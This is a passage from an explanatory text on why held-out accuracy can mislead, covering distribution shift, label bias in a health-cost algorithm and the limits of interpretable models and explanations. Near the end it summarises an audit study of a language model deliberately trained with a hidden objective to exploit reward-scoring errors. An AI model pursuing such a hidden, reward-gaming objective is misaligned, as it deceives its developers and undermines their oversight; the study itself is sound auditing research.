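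Miller and colleagues also prove that a line appears in an idealized setting with two classes, each a cloud of points. The shift weakens the signal, changes the amount of noise and moves the clouds' centers in a random direction. With many inputs, a random direction is almost at right angles to anything a model relies on, so this movement affects all models about equally. The proof assumes that the shift is independent of the models, which is not true when people act on predictions. If a hospital sends home the patients whom a model rates as low-risk, the model's predictions determine whose treatment changes.

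Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. The clearest was Camelyon17, a collection of breast cancer tissue images in which the shifted test images come from a hospital that supplied no training data. Models that were 95% accurate at the training hospitals ranged from about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new one.

### When better held-out accuracy goes with worse performance

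Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, looked more closely at the same tissue images. They produced 1,000 models by refitting the last layer of each of ten networks with ten random seeds, for between one and ten passes through the data. For nearly all ten networks, extra passes slightly raised accuracy at the familiar hospitals and lowered it at the new one. The pattern was clearer among 24,000 further models, fitted with a method designed to make them rely on different features.

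They also showed that a study could miss this inverse pattern. It disappeared when they kept only the ordinary models refitted for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together. A study that keeps only the models with the best held-out accuracy can also miss it, because it may discard the models that do best on other data.

Teney and colleagues found inverse patterns of varying strength in four of five other datasets. They say it is difficult to estimate how common such patterns are. The tissue-image result means that pursuing the last fraction of held-out accuracy can be harmful. It doesn't mean that a clearly worse model will do better at a new hospital, because the ordinary models differed very little in held-out accuracy.

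Labeling errors can produce the same reversal. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) fitted more than 400 networks to satellite images in which the region was misleadingly linked to the label. When they also corrupted each label with a probability of 0.5 and let the networks fit every label, including the wrong ones, networks that were more accurate on familiar data tended to be less accurate on shifted data. With clean labels, the two accuracies rose together. They also did so, though less closely, when the networks were trained on corrupted labels but didn't fit all of them.

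A network can fit a wrong label only by using details unrelated to the task. These details may do little harm until the data shift. In a simulated example with wrong labels, more training data raised accuracy on familiar data but lowered it on shifted data, because the larger dataset contained more errors to fit. The satellite experiment used an extreme amount of noise, so it shows that such a reversal can happen but not how often it does in practice.

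### Whether the benchmarks contained the harmful shifts

Other researchers have questioned the test data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, found that on seven datasets, careful ordinary fitting matched the best methods designed to cope with shifts. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025) argues that such results, and the line itself, arise because popular benchmarks lack the harmful shifts they are supposed to test. In the apple example, the second plant in such a benchmark would still get its bruised apples in green crates.

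An average can also hide a harmful shift. Suppose a more accurate model does 5 percentage points better than its rival on 90% of the shifted cases and 20 points worse on the other 10%. It is still 2.5 points better overall, so the models keep their ranking and the line still holds. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, argue that pooling different kinds of shifted cases can create the line. They used a program to search for exceptions and found meaningful groups of cases in widely used benchmarks where the line did not hold. Such a search can turn up some groups by chance, so a group is more convincing if models not used in the search also fail on it.

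Two models can also score nearly the same on a benchmark of mostly easy questions but differ greatly on the harder ones that matter to users. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) found such mismatches to be common in the 25 popular benchmarks it examined.

Neither side of the dispute has a representative sample of the changes that occur when models are in use. Miller's results are a good reason to prefer the more accurate of two very different models when the new data resemble the old, as with fresh photographs or later satellite images. They are a much weaker reason to do so for a small group of patients or once people act on a prediction. Google Flu Trends and the other failures can't show how often higher accuracy on the old data fails to carry over to new data, because they are well known because they failed.

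### A health score that predicted the wrong quantity

Tests on held-out data compare a model's predictions with a recorded outcome. A model that passes these tests can also fail because that outcome is a poor proxy for what its users need to know, even if the data never change.

US health systems use commercial algorithms to select patients with complex needs for extra care. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used algorithm. Among patients with the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients, with more signs of uncontrolled illness.

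The algorithm was trained to predict health care costs. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* explains that white patients had better access to care, so they were more likely to seek treatment and had higher costs than equally sick Black patients. According to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, the predictions of cost were equally good for both groups. A test of the model's accuracy in predicting costs would therefore have shown no fault, even with separate scores for Black and white patients.

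In an invented example, each chronic illness leads to $1,000 of spending a year for white patients and $700 for Black patients. A model predicts everyone's spending exactly, and a hospital offers extra care to anyone whose predicted spending is at least $3,500. White patients qualify with four illnesses, but Black patients need five. The model's error is zero on held-out patients, in later years and at any other hospital with the same inequality.

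Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that remedying the disparity would raise the percentage of Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. They did not get the higher figure by measuring the results of a refitted model. According to *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, they also showed that predicting a more direct measure of medical need, instead of spending, improved both accuracy and fairness. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that they studied a single algorithm at one academic medical center and warned that the findings might not apply elsewhere.

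To find this fault, someone had to measure illness separately and compare it with the score. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* has builders ask at the start whether the quantity they predict is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs.

### What other tests could have found

Several other tests could have exposed some of these faults, but each has gaps:

| Test | What it could show | What it could miss |
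|---|---|---|
| Later period | Changes that have begun, such as the extra defaults on loans from 2001 | Changes still to come, such as the 2009 influenza pandemic |
| Other sites | Local cues, such as hospital markers on X-rays | Habits that sites share, such as chest drains or extra care for asthma |
| Stress test | A suspected weakness, such as taxi routes with detours | Weaknesses nobody has thought of |
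| Simple baseline | Accuracy that a trivial rule can match, as with last week's influenza figure | Harm from a model that beats the rule, as with asthma |
| Subgroup check | Failures hidden by an average, such as missed collapsed lungs without drains | Groups that nobody has recorded, and a badly chosen outcome |
| Randomized trial | Benefit or harm from using the model | Rare harms and later changes |
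| Monitoring after release | Errors that appear in use, such as Google's two years of overestimates | Harm that makes a prediction come true, as with radiotherapy |

Baselines and subgroup checks take little extra work because they can often use the held-out data that builders already have. Comparing the X-ray networks with the rule that used only each hospital's pneumonia rate would have given their builders a clear warning.

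Subgroup checks need enough cases in each group. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tested several methods for removing misleading cues from image models and chose their settings by accuracy across groups in the validation data. The validation scores were well above the final test scores, and for one dataset they led to a setting that generalized worse than another. Some groups had only two validation cases. A model that guesses between two answers has a 25% chance of getting both cases right, so if a team tries 40 settings that all produce guesses, about ten will get every case in such a group right.

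Passing one stress test is also weak evidence that a model will pass another. D'Amour and colleagues found that language models' results on different stress tests usually had little correlation. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) found that two benchmarks, Waterbirds and NICO++, tended to rank methods for reducing reliance on misleading cues in opposite orders. D'Amour and colleagues suggest designing stress tests around each application's requirements, because a standard set may test for the wrong requirements.

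Correcting a weakness found by a stress test can lower accuracy on ordinary cases, but it doesn't always. The kidney model lost no accuracy when its builders removed the time of day. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), two models that answer questions about images did better on misleading images as more of these were used in fitting, but worse on ordinary ones. Such a loss suggests that the models had relied on the misleading cues for some of their accuracy on ordinary images, so a team that judges the correction by held-out accuracy may reject it.

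The result of a randomized trial depends on both the model and the people who use it. If doctors overrule the model's low risk scores for patients with asthma, a trial may find no harm, but the fault will remain when a hospital automates the decision.

Trials can also be too small to detect harm in one group. Suppose using a model doubles the death rate among low-risk asthma patients from 1% to 2%. A trial would need about 2,300 such patients with the model and 2,300 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level. If one low-risk patient in ten has asthma, the trial would have to enroll about 46,000 low-risk patients.

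Monitoring works best when outcomes arrive quickly. The CDC's influenza figures came within two weeks, but lenders had to wait two years to count the defaults their model had predicted. Some teams therefore watch for unfamiliar inputs, using methods that often rely on the model's confidence. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) warns that many of these methods fail when a strong misleading cue is present, because the model stays confident even when it is wrong. Counting a model's outputs can reveal some changes sooner, such as the surge in sepsis alerts when COVID-19 arrived.

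## Whether a readable model would have shown the faults

Builders who can read a model's whole rule may find a bad dependency even when every held-out case shares it. The argument for readable models combines three claims: that the fault is visible in the model's structure, that a person reading the model will notice it, and that this person will then repair the model correctly. The asthma rule is the standard example because the pneumonia team could read it and knew enough medicine to distrust it. But people can overlook a visible fault, or notice one and make the model worse.

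### The argument for readable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should make high-stakes decisions with models they can read. The usual alternative is to keep an opaque model and add a post-hoc explanation, which uses a second method to explain the fitted model's output. Rudin objects that such an explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the model perfectly, people could use it in place of the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and the user doesn't know which cases those are.

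An explanation can also match a model's output but misdescribe how the model works. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica approximated the score with a linear formula that included race, and concluded that the score depended on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race, so race can help approximate a score that doesn't use it. Saliency maps, like those made for the COVID-19 detectors, can look essentially the same for a correct label and a wrong one. Rudin shows this with two maps for one photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute".

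Some of the benefits she claims for readable models are practical. COMPAS ignores how serious the current charge is, and a judge who could read the formula would know to consider that separately. The score also needs more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms will have at least one error ($1-0.99^{130}$).

Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth, at least for tables of records with meaningful inputs, though many people accept opaque models because they believe in it. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, different algorithms fitted to the same data differed in performance by at most 1%. The team gained much more by interpreting the results, correcting the data and fitting again. On records from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules had about the same error rates as COMPAS. The list predicts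 an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and for anyone with more than three prior offenses.

The program that produced this list looks for the rules that minimize

$$\frac{\text{training cases misclassified}}{n}+\lambda\times\text{number of rules}.$$

With $\lambda=0.01$, the program adds a rule only if it corrects at least 1% of all cases. This keeps the list short but excludes any rule that helps only a group smaller than 1% of the population, however badly the model performs for that group.

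Rudin's argument about accuracy is strong for records like these, and the readable pneumonia model of 2015 supports it. She is less convincing about the chest X-ray network of Zech and colleagues, which had picked up the word "portable" on some images. Zech's team noticed this while using an opaque network, yet Rudin writes that with an interpretable model, or even an explained one, "this issue would never have gone unnoticed". Other signs of the hospital were spread over most of the image, so a reader would have had no single mark to find. Experiments can also test whether people notice such faults.

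### Equally accurate models with different curves

A reader can only find what a particular fitted model contains, and several models may fit the same data equally well. Suppose every room in an apartment building has a floor area of 20 square meters, and an apartment's heating bill is $2 per square meter. These formulas then predict every bill in the building perfectly:

$$2\times\text{area},\qquad \text{area}+20\times\text{rooms},\qquad 3\times\text{area}-20\times\text{rooms}.$$

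Someone who reads the last formula may conclude that extra rooms save heat, while someone who reads the first will think that rooms don't matter.

Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, found disagreements of this kind in real data. They compared algorithms for fitting generalized additive models, which add up one curve per input, on ten datasets. Two of the algorithms build the curves from small decision trees. The first works through all the inputs in turn, while the second always adds a tree for whichever input reduces the error most, so it tends to neglect weaker inputs. On records of 6,172 Florida defendants, the two had nearly equal losses (0.586 and 0.589), but the first algorithm's curves showed clear effects of race and the second's showed little or none. A reader of the second model might think the data contained no racial pattern, although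 the model could have absorbed it through other inputs correlated with race.

The choice of algorithm also determined whether a fault in the data was visible. Doctors in intensive care had usually not measured how well the healthier patients' lungs passed oxygen to the blood, and whoever prepared the data had filled the gaps with the average value, 332. Two of the three most accurate algorithms produced a curve in which the risk of death dropped sharply at 332, which a reader might investigate. The third could only draw smooth curves, so it blurred the drop and underestimated the risk for patients with nearby values.

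Chang and colleagues recommend the tree-based models that spread weight over many inputs. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025) is more skeptical. It describes several ways the data can fail to determine the curves, and urges restraint in calling such models interpretable or suitable for safety-critical use. A builder can partly deal with the problem by fitting several readable models and comparing them. Their held-out scores may be almost equal, but if their curves for race differ, the builder learns that the data don't determine its effect.

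Some philosophers doubt that readability should be the goal. Maya Krishnan argues in "Against Interpretability" (2020) that "interpretability" has no settled meaning, and that people want it for purposes, such as detecting discrimination, that they can often achieve in other ways. The sepsis alert supports her argument, since researchers found its main fault from its scores and the times of doctors' orders. Grote takes a similarly practical view of medical models in *The Allure of Simplicity*, where he considers opacity a problem insofar as it may prevent a model from working in new settings or lead clinicians to make worse decisions. One alternative he examines is reliabilism, which bases trust on a model's record of reliable performance, though the value of that record depends on the quality of the tests.

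### An apartment with three bathrooms

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether seeing a model's formula helps people catch its mistakes. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions. The researchers varied whether people could see the formula and, in the first three experiments, whether the model used two inputs or eight.

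The two-input formula added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Anyone who saw it could have worked out that it gave far too high a price for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, since the two extra bathrooms alone added $700,000.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-input formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. But people who could see a formula corrected the price of the three-bathroom apartment less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with prices divided by ten to resemble those elsewhere in the country, had the same result. The result disappeared in the third, where people wrote down their own estimate of every price before they saw the model.

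The researchers suspected that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the odd apartment. In the fourth experiment, they showed some people a message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people who saw the formula again corrected the price less than people who didn't. Both groups made larger corrections when they saw the message, and the difference between them was no longer significant.

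The participants were members of the public using one simple formula to price apartments, and they weren't looking for faults in it. The researchers, who were, found the weakness by reading the formula, so they knew to test an apartment with three bathrooms. They add that this would have been harder with an opaque model. Their experience is good evidence that a readable formula helps someone searching for a weakness, even though it made the participants less likely to correct a mistake.

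### Data scientists and planted errors

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, studied people who are supposed to find faults. They gave 11 data scientists and machine-learning researchers at a large technology company a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, using altered US census data from 1994. Six participants had an additive model with its curves. The other five had an opaque model and SHAP, a post-hoc method that divides each prediction among the inputs. The researchers had planted several problems in the data:

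| Planted problem | Participants who noticed, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| Age changed to 38, the average, for 10% of high earners | 4 |
| Education recorded twice in different forms | 3 |
| Working hours grouped into arbitrary ranges | 3 |
| Federal employees listed under three different names | 1 |

They did better on more general questions. Ten recognized that a model fitted to data from 1994 might not work today, and eight recognized that they couldn't improve the model by studying just 20 of its errors.

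The results for the planted problems may be too favorable, because the researchers asked directly about each affected input and counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as a success. The false ages produced a spike at 38 in the chart of age against income. One participant using the additive model saw the spike and accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

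Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half saw charts with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared to matter most. This group was less confident than the others that the model was reasonable, but few people in either group expressed suspicion about the data or the model. About two thirds of all participants leaned towards calling the model ready for use.

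The survey partly supports Rudin's preference for readable models over post-hoc explanations. People with the additive model read their charts more accurately than people with SHAP, and had less confidence in the model when the names were rearranged. Experience helped too, since people who had used machine learning for longer tended to give lower readiness ratings. But very few participants with either tool could say exactly what the scores on the charts meant.

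### Searching for an unknown cue

Builders of image models can rarely read the rule a model has learned, so they often rely on post-hoc explanations. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether these explanations reveal a cue that nobody has mentioned. They planted cues in the training images, such as a hospital tag on the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. They counted a network as faulty only if it switched more than 85% of other images to the matching class when the cue was added.

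In a study with 200 people, participants rated how likely they were to recommend a model that identified dog breeds, from 1 for "definitely not" to 5 for "definitely". The researchers told one randomly chosen group that the model might rely on misleading cues. These were the median ratings for a faulty model:

| Explanation shown | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Map of influential pixels (SmoothGrad) | 3 | 3 |
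| Importance of named concepts (TCAV) | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both the warning and TCAV rejected the faulty model. TCAV measures how much a network relies on a concept that the user chooses in advance, such as stripes, so it is most useful to someone who already suspects the right concept. Among people without a warning, explanations lowered the median rating from 4 to 3, but a 3 isn't a rejection. The influential training images also produced a median of 3 for a model that had no fault.

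The team also compared the explanations by computer. The pixel maps highlighted a visible tag when the network relied on it, but often also when the network didn't use it. The maps were unreliable for a blurred background, even if the researcher knew to look for one.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some post-hoc explanations may be effective at detecting unknown cues, and proposes a score for comparing kinds of explanation. Both papers can be right, because a computer may find a consistent difference between explanations of sound models and those of faulty ones that a person looking at a few images would miss.

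### Clinicians with a biased model

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested hospital clinicians in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, a randomized study in *JAMA*. The 457 participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without a model, they were right 73.0% of the time. For some cases, they then saw predictions from a deliberately biased model, such as one that favored diagnosing pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over.

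The biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Adding image-based explanations helped little, if at all. When clinicians also saw them, accuracy was still 9.1 points lower than without a model, and the difference between the two drops was not statistically significant.

Explanations may also add little when the model is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of studies with clinicians, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw a model's predictions, and to 88.5% when they also saw SmoothGrad maps. The second increase was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias.

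### A blind search inside a language model

Specialists can sometimes find a fault in an opaque model by searching for it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), researchers at Anthropic trained a language model to exploit errors in the scoring system that developers use to reward good answers. Four teams who did not know what the researchers had done then searched the model for anything concerning.

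The three teams that had the model's weights and training data all found its hidden objective. The fourth team could only send the model questions and read its answers, and it failed to find the objective. The successful teams' methods included searching the training data, eliciting revealing behavior from the model, and using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features. Researchers try to identify each feature from the text that activates it.

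This shows that people can find a planted fault in a model even when it isn't a short formula. But the test involved only one model and four teams. The training data also contained evidence of the fault, so the result doesn't show how well the teams would have done with the internal features alone. The teams also knew they were looking for problems, which may be much of the reason they did better than Kaur's data scientists, though the tasks were too different to compare directly.

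### Knowing enough to notice and repair a fault

People notice a strange term only if they know what to expect. A reader who doesn't know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous has no reason to question a rule that lowers the predicted risk for asthma patients. People can also invent a reason for almost any pattern. One participant in Kaur's survey approved of a model partly because it "correctly" gave widowed people a higher chance of a high income, reasoning that they were more likely to inherit assets.

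A wrong term is harder to catch when it looks plausible. Suppose five of a model's 50 terms are wrong, and a doctor questions every term that looks odd, which includes two of the wrong terms and five correct ones. Three of the remaining 43 terms are wrong, so the share of wrong terms among those the doctor trusts has only fallen from 10% to 7%. If the doctor deletes all the odd terms without checking them further, the model also loses five correct ones. The influenza queries on Google's revised list looked sensible, so they would probably have passed such a review.

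The intensive care records show how hard a repair can be even after someone has noticed the fault. In an invented version, 1,000 patients have the value 332. Doctors didn't measure 900 of them, whose risk of death is 3%, and the other 100 really did have a reading of 332 and a risk of 10%. A model that sees only the number gives everyone the average:

$$0.9\times3\%+0.1\times10\%=3.7\%.$$

An editor who sees the dip might redraw the curve to match the neighboring values, at 10%. The prediction is then right for the 100 measured patients but more than three times too high for the other 900. A better repair is to record "not measured" as a separate input, but the editor then has to know where the 332s came from, which the curve doesn't show. Even the repaired model will depend on doctors continuing to skip the measurement for healthier patients.

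Removing a suspicious input can also cause harm. When Chang and colleagues removed race from a model that predicted incomes from census data, its overall loss rose by only 0.15%, but the loss for the 311 people in the American Indian and Eskimo category rose by 5.6%. The group is small, so the exact figure is uncertain. There may be good legal or ethical reasons to leave race out, but anyone who does so should check how the change affects each group.

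### What isn't in the formula

Even an expert cannot find some faults by reading a model. Suppose two farms record weekly rainfall and the weight of their tomato crop. On one farm, the plants tolerate drought. On the other, a worker waters them in dry weeks without recording it. If the two farms' records are identical, the same fitting procedure gives both the same model, with a nearly flat curve for rainfall. When the worker leaves, the model fails on the second farm but not on the first.

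Both farms have the same formula, so reading it can't show which one will have the problem. Someone would have to visit the farms to find the difference. A reader who knows that tomatoes normally need water might notice the flat curve and decide to visit.

Reading a model also does not reveal changes that have not happened yet. Anyone could read a short mortgage formula in 2000, but its coefficients contained no information about how carefully lenders would screen borrowers in 2006. An economist might have predicted the change in screening from lenders' incentives to sell loans, then used the formula to work out which predictions would become less accurate.

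A formula also doesn't show whether its builders chose the right outcome to predict. The health score that selected patients for extra care was fitted to predict costs. A doctor who read its weights might have found them all reasonable, because patients with more illnesses do cost more. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, recommends asking seven questions about any tool. One of them is more useful than reading the weights: what did the model predict, and how did its builders define the label? The health score's builders could have answered that question without disclosing the weights.
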